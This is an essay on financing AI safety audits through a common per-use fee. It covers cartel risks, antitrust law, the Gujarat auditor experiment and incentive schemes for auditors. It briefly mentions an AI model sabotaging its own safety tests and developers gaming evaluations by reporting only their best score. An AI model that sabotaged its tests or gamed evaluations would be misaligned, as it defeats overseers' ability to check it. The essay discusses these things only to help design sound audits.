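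When more than a certain number of firms compete, they keep racing even though reaching AGI would on average leave them worse off. A firm that drops out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but it reduces the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms and increases it when there are many. A large fee on a handful of developers could therefore increase the risk, unless the audits did more good than the safety work the fee displaced. A fee of 0.1 percent of revenue is probably too small for this to matter.

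An audit fund could also make firms' safety commitments more convincing by paying outside auditors to check whether firms keep them. According to the University of Chicago, a firm that convincingly commits to slower, safer development leads its rivals to slow down too.

### Why the models disagree about competition

Competition leads Tsoy's client firms to spend more on safety than is good for their joint profit, but it leads developers in the race models to neglect safety. The main reason is that a client firm with fewer accidents, such as a travel agency, has lower costs and can win customers from its competitors, while a developer that takes an extra year to make its model safe may lose customers to a rival that didn't. If travel agencies also had to delay their chatbots by a year to make them safe, and the first to launch kept most of the customers, they would have less reason to overspend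 on safety.

A developer's incentive to prevent an accident also depends on who the accident would hurt. Bad advice about a cancelled booking mostly hurts the agency that gave it, so the agency has a good reason to prevent it. A catastrophe would hurt every developer, so a developer acting alone pays the whole cost of being careful but counts only part of the benefit, as in Gan's model.

Real AI companies face both routine errors and rare, catastrophic flaws. Competition probably pushes them to fix errors that customers notice and blame them for, and customers may pay for private audits that confirm the fixes. Competition gives companies much less reason to look for rare, catastrophic flaws when looking would delay a release. A common fund that spent most of its money on routine errors would largely duplicate work that companies already have reason to do.

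## When a common fee raises prices and shuts out rivals

In the worked example, the fund spends everything it collects on audits. If some of the money goes back to the developers instead, a per-use fee can work as a price agreement, because it raises each developer's cost of making another sale while the group keeps the returned money. Users then pay more and may get no extra safety.

### How a refunded fee imitates a cartel

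Suppose four developers pay a fee on each unit of use, the fund returns all the money to them in equal shares, and any audits are too superficial to affect users' trust. When a developer decides whether to sell one more unit, it counts the fee as a cost but treats its refund as fixed, since most of the refund comes from its rivals' sales. So each developer sells less, and the price rises.

With v(A) at zero, the formula for total use becomes

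Q = n(a − c − f)/(n + 1)

Because the fee comes back, the developers' joint profit is the price above production cost multiplied by total use:

(a − c − Q)Q

This is highest at Q = (a − c)/2, the amount that a single seller would choose. The developers reach it by setting

f = (a − c)(n − 1)/(2n)

The table uses a − c = 10, as before.

| Developers | Fee they would choose | Total use, without and with the fee | Joint profit | Users' gain |
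|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0 → 5.0 | 25.0 → 25.0 | 12.5 → 12.5 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 6.7 → 5.0 | 22.2 → 25.0 | 22.2 → 12.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 8.0 → 5.0 | 16.0 → 25.0 | 32.0 → 12.5 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 9.1 → 5.0 | 8.3 → 25.0 | 41.3 → 12.5 |

A single seller wants no such fee because it already charges the monopoly price. With more rivals, developers lose more profit to competition and need a larger fee to recover it. With four developers, the fee is almost five times the 0.78 they would choose if the fund spent all the money on audits that users valued.

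The fee's effect on prices depends on how the refunds are divided. If each developer got back what it had paid, the fee would have no effect, because the developer would recover the full fee on every sale. When four developers share the refunds equally, each recovers a quarter of the fee on its own sales. Developers who took this into account would need a fee of 5 to reach the same price.

A common per-use fee can raise developers' profit even if the audits are worthless and only part of the money returns to them. Four developers bear only 40 percent of the fee, so they gain if more than 40 percent of it comes back. With ten developers, the threshold is 18 percent. If half the money came back, four developers would choose a fee of 1.67. Their joint profit would rise by 0.7, while users would lose 9.8, or almost $15 for every dollar the developers gained.

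Economists know this device from patent licensing. Carl Shapiro pointed out in 1985 that two rivals can reach the monopoly price by licensing patents to each other for a royalty on each unit sold. In the two-developer example, each would pay the other $2.50 per unit and sell 2.5 units. Each would pay and receive $6.25, so the royalties would cancel out, but both developers would have held back sales to avoid paying them. This can work even if the patents are worthless. A patent pool that charges its members a common royalty and divides the income among them can have the same effect.

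Doh-Shin Jeon and Yassine Lefouili showed in *Cross-Licensing and Competition* (2018) that rivals can reach the monopoly outcome even if each pair negotiates its royalties separately. Separate agreements in which developers pay to test each other's models could therefore create the same danger as one central fund.

### How the money could come back

Cash refunds would be easy to spot, but a fund could also return money to its members by buying things from them. The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of OpenAI's API credits. Suppose a fund paid list price for those credits as part of a $1 million audit, and supplying them cost OpenAI $160,000. OpenAI would make $240,000 on the sale, so 24 percent of the audit money would return to the industry as profit. That share is below the threshold for four developers but above the threshold for ten.

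A fund can also save its members money by paying for tests that they would have bought anyway. If five developers each spent $3 million a year on outside tests and the fund took these over, together they would save $15 million a year, or 60 percent of a $25 million budget. However, once the fund has replaced the old tests, a higher fee saves the developers nothing more, so the savings could make a small fee profitable but could not support a large price rise.

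At the rates that audits need, the fee would be a weak tool for fixing prices. A fee of 0.1 percent of revenue could raise prices by about 0.1 percent at most, even if the developers got all of it back. To raise prices by several percent, they would have to collect far more than auditors could spend. At Anthropic and OpenAI's third-quarter revenue pace, a 10 percent fee would raise $10.8 billion a year, over 400 times the $25 million that AAL-3 audits of five developers might cost. A fund with much more money than its audits cost would be the warning sign, especially if nobody outside the industry could see where the rest went.

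### Large members, small members and entrants

Members of different sizes could easily agree on a refunded fee. Suppose one developer sells four units and four smaller ones sell one unit each. A fee of one cent costs the large developer about 1.3 cents in lost profit and each small one about 0.3 cents. The fund collects about 8 cents. Either equal refunds of 1.6 cents or refunds in proportion to past sales would leave all five better off. The voting rule would determine how they divided the gain, which would come at users' expense.

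Even if the fund spends all the money on audits, the voting rule can favor some members over others. If votes were proportional to fees and Anthropic and OpenAI were the only members, Anthropic would hold about 63 percent of the votes at its third-quarter pace. A dominant member could then choose the fee base and the audits that hurt its rivals most. Giving each member one vote would prevent this, but it would let several small developers decide how to spend a large developer's money.

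A flat charge is hardest on entrants. A $600,000 charge, enough for a basic audit, would be 12 percent of revenue for a start-up with $5 million in sales and less than 0.001 percent for Anthropic. A fee of 0.1 percent of revenue would cost the start-up $5,000. Established developers would then pay for most of the start-up's audit, which gives them a reason to prefer the flat charge or to keep the start-up out.

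How a large refunded fee affects entry depends on who pays the fee and who shares the refund. In the next table, a fifth developer enters the market while the fee stays at 3.75.

| Arrangement | Price above production cost | Entrant's profit | Each founder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Founders pay and get refunds; entrant does neither | 4.2 | 17.4 | 1.7 |
| All five pay; only founders get refunds | 4.8 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
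| All five pay and share refunds equally | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

An entrant that pays no fee would take more than 70 percent of the market. The founders would do better to cut the fee to 1.25, but even then they would earn only slightly more than with no fee. A fee that works as a cartel is therefore fragile unless outsiders also pay it. If the founders can make the entrant pay while keeping the refunds for themselves, they earn almost as much as they did before it arrived, and the entrant earns less than half of what it would without a fee.

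Developers who wanted to use the fee to raise prices would have a strong reason to make it compulsory, for example by persuading large customers to buy only from members. Honest developers would also want it to be compulsory, to stop free riding. The two groups would use the money differently, so an outsider should be more suspicious of a compulsory fee if the founders control the spending.

A fee too small to support a cartel would drive away few customers. GPT-6 Astra's list prices are already more than three times those of Gemini 4 Neon, so few people would switch models to avoid a 0.1 percent fee. A 10 percent fee might send many customers to developers outside the fund or to self-hosted models, where a per-use fee is hard to collect. Some of them would end up using models that nobody had audited.

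### How American courts might treat the fee

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide markets without considering the firms' reasons, an approach called the per se rule. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

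Felstead warns that if AI labs promised not to undercut each other so that they could all afford safety research, a court could treat the promise as price fixing, however good their intentions. A per-use audit fee is similar in that developers would be agreeing on part of the cost of every sale, knowing that they would pass most of it on to customers, although each would still set its own price.

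An industry fund for electrical contractors shows how an agreement on a common fee can end up in court. Members of the National Electrical Contractors Association paid 1 percent of their payroll into the fund. The money helped cover the cost of bargaining with the electricians' union and paid for some research and education, according to the court opinion *814 F.2d 358*. In 1976, the association and the union agreed that the union would demand the same 1 percent from contractors that didn't belong to the association. Those contractors sued, calling the agreement a cartel.

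According to the Fourth Circuit's *National Electrical Contractors Association, Inc. v. National Constructors Association* (1982), a trial court found illegal price fixing and issued a permanent injunction, which the association and the union appealed. The trial court ruled against the scheme even though it funded research and education. The scheme made outsiders pay for an organisation of their competitors, which a voluntary audit fund would not do. The more an audit fund charged non-members, the more it would resemble this scheme.

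Safety is a weak defence for an agreement on prices. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous engineering. One antitrust expert, quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), argues that this decision may stop agencies and courts from weighing safety against harm to competition at all.

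Developers would have a better chance of defending the fee if they could show that it was a necessary part of a useful joint project, because under the ancillary restraints doctrine courts apply the rule of reason to restrictions that support a legitimate collaboration. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* gives the example of Together for Sustainability, through which more than 50 chemical companies share assessments and audits of their suppliers. It shows that competitors can work together on audits, but it doesn't settle whether they may add a fee to every unit they sell to pay for them.

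The developers' opponents would ask why a lump sum couldn't pay for the same audits. A lump sum wouldn't change the cost of each sale, so it would be much harder to attack as price fixing. The developers could truthfully answer that they would pay for far less auditing that way, as in the worked example. But they would pay for more under a per-use fee because they pass most of it on to users, and telling a judge this would also help their opponents.

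Congress has given joint research some protection through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists among the laws that could cover joint safety work. The act guarantees qualifying projects the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. However, it excludes agreements that restrict output. An audit fee sets no limit on output, but a large refunded fee reduces output by raising prices, and an opponent would argue that this was its purpose. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* concludes that the existing safe harbours offer only partial protection to AI companies that agree to slow development together. A small audit fee is less drastic than such an agreement and should be easier to defend.

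### Whether developers need a safe harbour

A safe harbour protects firms from legal action if they meet stated conditions. An exemption goes further and takes the conduct outside antitrust law. Enforcement agencies issue guidance to explain how they read the existing law, but it doesn't bind the courts.

American firms currently have little guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on the subject in December 2024. In February 2026, the Justice Department announced a joint inquiry into replacing them, with public comment invited on topics including licensing, data sharing and algorithmic pricing. The agencies were still working on the update on 1 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

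Supporters of a safe harbour worry most about useful projects that never start. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust law may be why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 joint evaluation to models that were already public. Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, told the inquiry that mistaken caution is especially harmful in new industries, because nobody sees the products and standards that it prevents. In his comment, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026), he asks the agencies to say that they will ordinarily leave joint safety testing alone.

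But Abbott's safe harbour would exclude bare agreements on price, restrictions unrelated to the project's purpose, and access rules that shut out rivals without a technical or investment-based reason. A refunded fee would not qualify. A fee spent entirely on audits might qualify if the agencies accepted it as part of the testing project, but that is uncertain even under this favourable proposal.

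The debate intensified in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a narrow waiver for safety cooperation. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies as asking Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them slow development together. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse.

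FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that the companies were "asking for barriers to entry" (Nylen, 2026, *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says*). Some smaller technology companies have also questioned whether an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*). An audit fund could strengthen those developers even without raising prices. A company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it (aicentral, *The "Safety" Cartel*).

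Other critics say that the law already allows companies to cooperate on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division until 2024, argues in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* that legitimate cooperation therefore needs no exemption. The developers' conduct gives his argument some support. OpenAI's policy chief said in September that the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and four developers had earlier let METR assess them in a joint pilot. Neither project required the developers to agree on a charge for each sale, though, so these examples are stronger evidence about shared audits than about the fee.

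Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells firms how it views a specific proposal. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the department's antitrust work, said on 17 September that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one.

A review letter would suit an audit fund because much depends on details that a general rule can't cover in advance, such as who gets the surplus and what the fund buys from its members. But state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Only legislation could fully remove that risk, and the experts feared that Congress would write a rule that soon went out of date. Alternatively, a law could require the fee. Felstead notes that developers who paused work because a law required it would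 not violate antitrust law, and the same reasoning should apply to paying a compulsory fee.

### The European position

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly prohibits agreements between firms that "directly or indirectly fix purchase or selling prices". The word "indirectly" could cover a common fee that firms pass on to customers. The article allows an otherwise illegal agreement if it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only indispensable restrictions and leaves enough competition in place.

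A fund that spent everything on audits would have a reasonable argument on the first two conditions. Indispensability would be harder to show, since the developers could pay lump sums instead. A refund of the fee would almost certainly fail that test, because the audits could be done without it.

The EU also exempts some joint research automatically, under Regulation 2023/1066. Its recitals, which Felstead quotes, say that cooperation is most likely to bring progress if the partners "contribute complementary skills, assets or activities". Developers that only pay into a fund fit this description less well than developers that share testing tools. Competitors qualify only if their combined market share is at most 25 percent when they sign the agreement, and the exemption doesn't cover price fixing. The largest AI developers together would probably exceed that share. They would probably also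 exceed the 25 percent threshold that, as aicentral reports, the International Center for Law & Economics proposed to the American inquiry.

Competition law applies to buyers as well as sellers, so it could apply to a fund that hires auditors for a whole industry. In 2020, the European Commission fined several buyers of ethylene, a chemical used in plastics, a total of €260 million for coordinating their negotiations to push down a benchmark price. If an audit fund hired most of the available safety auditors, it could hold down their pay, and some might leave for better-paid jobs at the companies they audit. Lawsuits can also cost far more than the fine. According to Mondaq, ethylene sellers had claimed more than €10 billion in damages by mid-2026, though courts may award less.

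### Which safeguards would work

Banning refunds to developers would do the most to stop price fixing, because developers would then want a fee only for what the audits are worth to them. The ban would also have to cover indirect refunds, so the fund should pay members no more than the cost of supplying computing and API credits, and it should publish every payment to a member or a company that a member partly owns. It would be harder to police the savings members make when the fund pays for outside tests they already buy. The fund could require members to maintain their own spending on these tests, but they would dispute how much they would have spent without it.

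A fee cap tied to audited costs would limit the damage if the ban didn't fully work. The fund would publish a budget for the year's audits and divide it by expected use to get the rate, so the rate would fall as use grew. An accountant would check the spending, and any surplus would reduce the next year's rate for everyone, including new members. But a cap tied to costs gives the fund little reason to keep them low, and a padded budget would pass the accountant's check as long as the money went to real audits.

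Having an independent board set the fee would mostly help outsiders. Developers prefer a fee below the efficient one, so a board that cared about the public might well choose a higher fee than they would, and a high fee is therefore not proof of a cartel. A separate board also might not protect anyone from a lawsuit. In the electrical contractors' case, *National Constructors v. National Elec. Contractors* (District of Maryland, 1980), the plaintiffs sued the fund's trustees both as trustees and as individuals. At a minimum, no board member should work for a developer, and each developer should decide alone how much of the fee to add to its prices.

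Open membership would protect entrants but not users. In the entry example, the price stays just as high when the fifth developer gets an equal share of the refunds, and that developer has less reason to complain. If the fund does spend the money on audits, entrants need open membership because customers may start to require a published audit before doing business with a developer. An entrant would then need an auditor as much as it needs membership. Specialists are so scarce that the fund could admit a newcomer and leave it waiting a year for its first audit. The rules should therefore guarantee new members an audit by a fixed date, even if a larger member has to wait.

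## The Gujarat experiment in paying auditors from a common pool

Capping the fee and banning refunds would stop an audit fund from working as a cartel, but neither would make its auditors honest. The best evidence on auditor honesty comes from a two-year field experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). A central pool took over paying the auditors of about half the factories. The researchers measured how often auditors gave false reports and whether the factories then polluted less.

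### How plants bought clean reports

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections seemed unable to enforce pollution limits. The scheme required each plant in the study to hire a certified private auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the air and wastewater, and sent a yearly report to the plant and the state regulator. A plant that submitted no report risked losing its water and electricity.

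On paper, the safeguards were strong. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could keep the same plant for more than three years in a row. (The proposed AI Assessment Fund would also rotate auditors.)

But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor, and the prices suggest they did. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants under the old rules reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

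### What the researchers changed

The study covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
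- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the college's for each pollutant and divided it by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings, a measure of how widely they varied. They averaged these scores for water and for air, then averaged the two results. A perfect match scored zero, so an auditor could earn top pay for accurately reporting that a plant was clean. Errors in opposite directions could cancel out, so the formula penalized consistent underreporting of pollution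 more than careless errors.

The researchers raised the money for the pool, so the plants did not pay into it. The plants also had no say in who audited them or who did the re-checks. Because the audited firms did not control the pool, the results may not apply to a fund whose managers answer to AI developers.

### How much false reporting fell

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors that they might. For airborne particles from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants as over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59 percent were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have invented numbers low enough to pass but not so low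 that they would attract attention.

The next table covers all the pollutants and compares the auditors' readings with the colleges' readings at the same plants.

| Gap between auditors and colleges | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings that auditors put within the limit | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Extra readings that auditors put just below the limit | 27 percentage points | 8.5 percentage points |
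| Average understatement of pollution | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

The new rules cut false passes by about 80 percent. For air pollutants, false passes disappeared, while for water about two-fifths of them remained.

Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. Better firms joining the scheme therefore can't explain the improvement. A stricter version of this comparison, which also used the colleges' readings, gave a result in the same direction but was too imprecise to rule out chance.

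### Why only the worst polluters cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new rules than at those under the old rules. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1 percent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, although the researchers give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

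The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Nearly all the improvement came from roughly the dirtiest fifth of the readings, probably because only plants that expected serious punishment had reason to fear an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power over 70 percent of the time when it found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when a plant was less than 50 percent over.

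An industry-run AI fund would not have the Gujarat regulator's power to cut off a violator's electricity. If a developer receives a damning report in private and no regulator, insurer or customer acts on it, the developer may have little reason to change anything.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the new rules cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. These figures depend on strong assumptions about the damage pollution does and leave out some of the plants' clean-up costs.

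### Whether pooled pay works alone

The experiment can't isolate the effect of pooled pay, because every plant that received it also received random assignment and re-checks, and auditors' average pay nearly doubled at the same time. Testing every combination of the four parts would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too small to give useful results. The table shows the available evidence for each part.

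| What changed | What happened | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All four parts together | False passes fell by about 80 percent | Strong: a randomised comparison, with independent re-measurement |
| Assignment, pooled pay and re-checks, before accuracy pay began | Auditors reported more pollution from the first season | Fairly strong: randomised, but without re-measurement at plants under the old rules that year |
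| Pay for accuracy | Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when it began | Moderate: something else could have changed at the same time |
| Re-checks | Auditors who had recently faced one became more accurate at plants under the old rules, but not at plants under the new ones | Tentative |
| Pooled pay alone | Unknown | None |

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If a pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses it, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient. Re-checks alone leave that incentive in place, and random assignment alone fails if the pay doesn't cover the cost of the work. They expect that without re-checks, auditors would pocket higher pay or hand some of it back to the plant.

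These arguments are convincing, but the experiment did not test them separately, so it provides no evidence on pooled payment alone. It therefore gives little support to an AI fund that pools the money but lets each developer pick its auditor from an approved list.

### Re-checking an AI audit

Pollution is easy to re-check because a second team can put the same instrument in the same chimney. Some AI audit work is almost as easy to repeat. If an auditor reports that a model refused 98 out of 100 dangerous requests, another team can send the same requests to a saved copy of the model, repeating each one several times because the model's answers vary.

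The most valuable findings are often judgements on which two honest teams could disagree, such as whether a company's staff would notice a model sabotaging its own safety tests. If the fund cut an auditor's pay whenever a second team disagreed, auditors would learn to predict each other's opinions instead of reporting their own.

One solution is to plant something for the auditor to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI fund could arrange for a few of a developer's staff to hide a known weakness, such as a gap in the monitoring records, before the auditors arrive. This would show whether the auditors can find and are willing to report that kind of weakness, but not kinds that nobody thought to plant. It would fail if the developer tipped off the auditors.

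The re-check also has to cover the auditors' tools. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) finds that practitioners want to know how reliable an AI auditing agent is, why it chose particular tests and whether those tests reflect current methods of attack. It recommends recording each version of the agents and their instructions, and evaluating them regularly. A second team using the same agents could repeat the first team's mistakes and wrongly conclude that the audit was accurate.

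### Few auditors and few clients

Gujarat had 42 audit firms for 473 plants in the first year, but an AI fund might have only five auditors and five developers. If each developer were audited once a year, re-checking 20 percent of audits would mean one re-check a year. Each auditor would face one about every five years, which is unlikely to worry them. The fund would do better to re-check a randomly chosen part of every audit.

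Random assignment is also harder with so few auditors, since only one or two may have the skills for a particular job. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where learning a client's business takes time. Longer assignments would suit AI and would preserve the main protection as long as the developer couldn't end them early.

Having few auditors could help in one way, because a large, well-known auditor has more to lose from a scandal. But Duflo and colleagues point out that, without regulatory oversight, even very concentrated audit markets in the United States have failed to keep reporting reliable.

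Finding someone independent to re-check the audits may be the hardest part of applying this design to AI. Gujarat used engineering colleges, which had experience measuring pollution but could not take over the auditors' clients because the rules reserved those plants for private firms. In AI, anyone qualified to re-check an audit would often be the auditor's competitor, future partner or future employer.

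A government body could fill this role. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares who does the auditing in nine systems from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Public bodies tend to be more involved where harm to outsiders could be severe, risks are uncertain, information is sensitive and claims are expensive to verify. All of these conditions apply to advanced AI. The paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need inside access to models, and that public money and industry fees together pay for public and outside auditors. It does not measure which arrangement finds the most problems.

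Another problem is that some companies skip the audit. In a typical year, about three in ten Gujarat plants submitted no audit report, even though the penalty could be closure. Some had shut down or claimed to be exempt, but the researchers found signs that, among plants under the old rules, especially dirty ones were avoiding audits. A voluntary AI fund has no comparable penalty, so the developers with the most to hide will probably stay away.

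### Why paying only for bad news can backfire

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) argues that paying auditors a bounty only when they catch a developer doing something unsafe would drive good auditors out of the market. A fund might consider paying this way because an auditor that finds no problems may not have done any work.

In their model, AI firms race in pairs to build a valuable new system. A careless firm works faster but may cause a disaster that wipes out its gains. In one of the paper's examples, a careless firm is 1.5 times as fast and has a 60 percent chance of disaster. The formulas then give the following returns, leaving out the everyday profit that every firm earns:

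- If both firms are careful, each earns 49.
- If both are careless, each earns 30.
- If only one is careful and there is no effective auditor, the careful firm earns −1, because it pays for safety and loses the race.

Both firms would be better off if both were careful, but neither wants to be careful alone. A good auditor can change this. Suppose it catches a careless firm 60 percent of the time and forces it to slow to half the speed of a careful one. A firm with a careless rival then earns 39 by being careful and only 25 by being careless.

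The auditor chooses whether to be good or poor. Without government support, a good auditor loses 1 per client, while a poor auditor breaks even and catches no careless firms. The government can pay 1.2 per client in one of two ways. A bounty goes only to auditors that catch a careless firm. A "vigilant" payment goes to every auditor, but the government takes it back if the auditor misses a careless firm. The table shows the auditor's profit or loss.

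| How the firms behave | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Vigilant, good auditor | Vigilant, poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always careless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Careful only when the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most, because firms in the model can see how good their auditor is before they decide how to behave. Under the bounty, a good auditor deters its clients from being careless, so it finds nothing and earns nothing to cover its costs. It does better by becoming a poor auditor, and its clients then become careless. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because a good auditor still finds nothing.

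A vigilant payment rewards the auditor for deterring carelessness. The good auditor keeps its 1.2 and makes a small profit, while the poor auditor has to give the money back. For this to work, the payment g must satisfy

g > d/(1 − p²)

Here d is the extra cost of being a good auditor, and p is a poor auditor's chance of catching a careless firm. With d = 1 and p = 0, any payment above 1 is enough. If poor auditors catch 30 percent of careless firms, the payment has to be above 1.10, because poor auditors sometimes keep the money too.

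Bova and colleagues then let 50 auditors and 50 firms learn by copying peers who earn more. Under bounties, the auditors end up doing poor work and the firms end up careless. Under vigilant payments, many but not all auditors become good, because once every firm is careful, a poor auditor keeps the payment without doing the work (top row of the table). Some auditors therefore grow lazy until some firms become careless again.

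Very large payments also have a drawback, because they keep strict auditors at work even where the risks are low and society would prefer faster progress. This drawback matters less when AI harms outsiders. In the model, more generous payments are better if that harm is about a fifth as large as the benefit of getting the new technology early.

### Vigilant payments in an industry fund

In the model, the government pays the auditors and requires every firm to have one. It also monitors AI incidents, so it can discover what an auditor missed. The managers of an industry fund would have to monitor incidents themselves, and exposing a missed danger would embarrass the auditor, the developer and the fund. It would be safer to have an outside body do the monitoring.

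Another difficulty is that a hidden flaw may not cause trouble for years, and by then the auditor may have spent the money. The fund could hold back part of each payment for a few years, though small nonprofits might struggle to wait. If the possible loss were too large, auditors might refuse the work.

The case is also weaker because the frontier AI industry has fewer than ten firms. In the later published version, *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), reducing the number of AI firms to ten makes the payments less effective, though reducing the number of auditors from 50 to about ten makes no difference.

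Bova also warns that reputation can work like a bounty. If auditors win future work mainly by exposing unsafe behaviour, they have a reason to exaggerate what they find at a careful company. An AI evaluator that attracts donations by publishing alarming results could face the same temptation, even if every developer pays it a flat fee. Gujarat avoided this problem by tying auditors' pay to accuracy, which penalised them for overstating pollution as well as understating it.

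### A simulation of captured evaluators

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* includes a small simulation of evaluator capture, where an evaluator comes to serve the interests of the companies it tests. It has six AI developers, one evaluator and 51 groups of customers. In the version discussed here, language models make decisions for organisations such as developers and regulators over 40 monthly rounds.

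The simulation can represent capture by letting developers submit several versions of a model and keep the best score, and by granting early access. Keeping the best score inflates developers' results even if nobody lies. For example, if scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five equally good versions will score about 2.3 points above their true level on average.

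The capture test with language models used only two random seeds (the starting points for the simulation's chance events), which is far too few to separate the effect of capture from luck. The paper's main statistical claims come from 50 seeds per condition, in a simpler version where fixed rules replace the language models. Even with those runs, the paper presents the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not predictions.

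The simulation also leaves out competing evaluators, evaluators' reputations, conflict-of-interest disclosure and later checks on a benchmark's integrity, so it can't show whether a common pool or independent re-checks would prevent capture. At best, it suggests what to watch for, such as a developer that takes a test five times and reports only one result.

### What a larger fee can buy

If each developer chose its own auditor and nobody re-checked the results, much of the money from a per-use fee could be spent on reports like the ones Gujarat's plants used to buy. A larger fee would then pay for more of those reports.

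The safeguards are cheap by comparison. AAL-3 audits of five developers might cost $25 million a year. Re-checks costing another fifth of that would bring the total to $30 million, which Anthropic and OpenAI alone could cover with a fee of about 0.028 percent of revenue at their third-quarter pace. Assigning auditors independently would cost very little, but developers would have to give up choosing who inspects them, which they may find harder to accept than a higher fee. Without independent assignment, the Gujarat results offer little reason to expect more truthful audits.

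## Farm levies and whether producers set them at the right level

In Gujarat, the researchers fixed the auditors' pay, so the experiment can't show how much auditing the plants would have chosen to buy. Farmers in several countries do make a similar choice. The growers of a crop vote on a charge for each unit they sell, to fund research or advertising that should help all of them. Economists have worked out when growers would choose the charge that is also best for society.

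### How growers vote on a levy

Americans call these levies checkoffs. Corn growers in Georgia pay one cent a bushel to a state commission that funds education, promotion and research, and they vote every three years on whether to keep the levy. The Georgia Department of Agriculture's *Georgia Corn Growers Vote to Continue Corn Commission Assessments* (2026) reports that nearly 84 percent of ballots favoured keeping it until 2029 at the same rate.

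Australian wool growers vote on the levy rate itself. They pay 1.5 percent of the sale price of their shorn wool to Australian Wool Innovation, a company they own, which spends it on research, development and marketing. The company must hold a poll every three years. Its *Voter Information Memorandum* (2024) lists four rates that growers could rank: 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 percent. Growers who sold more wool had more votes.

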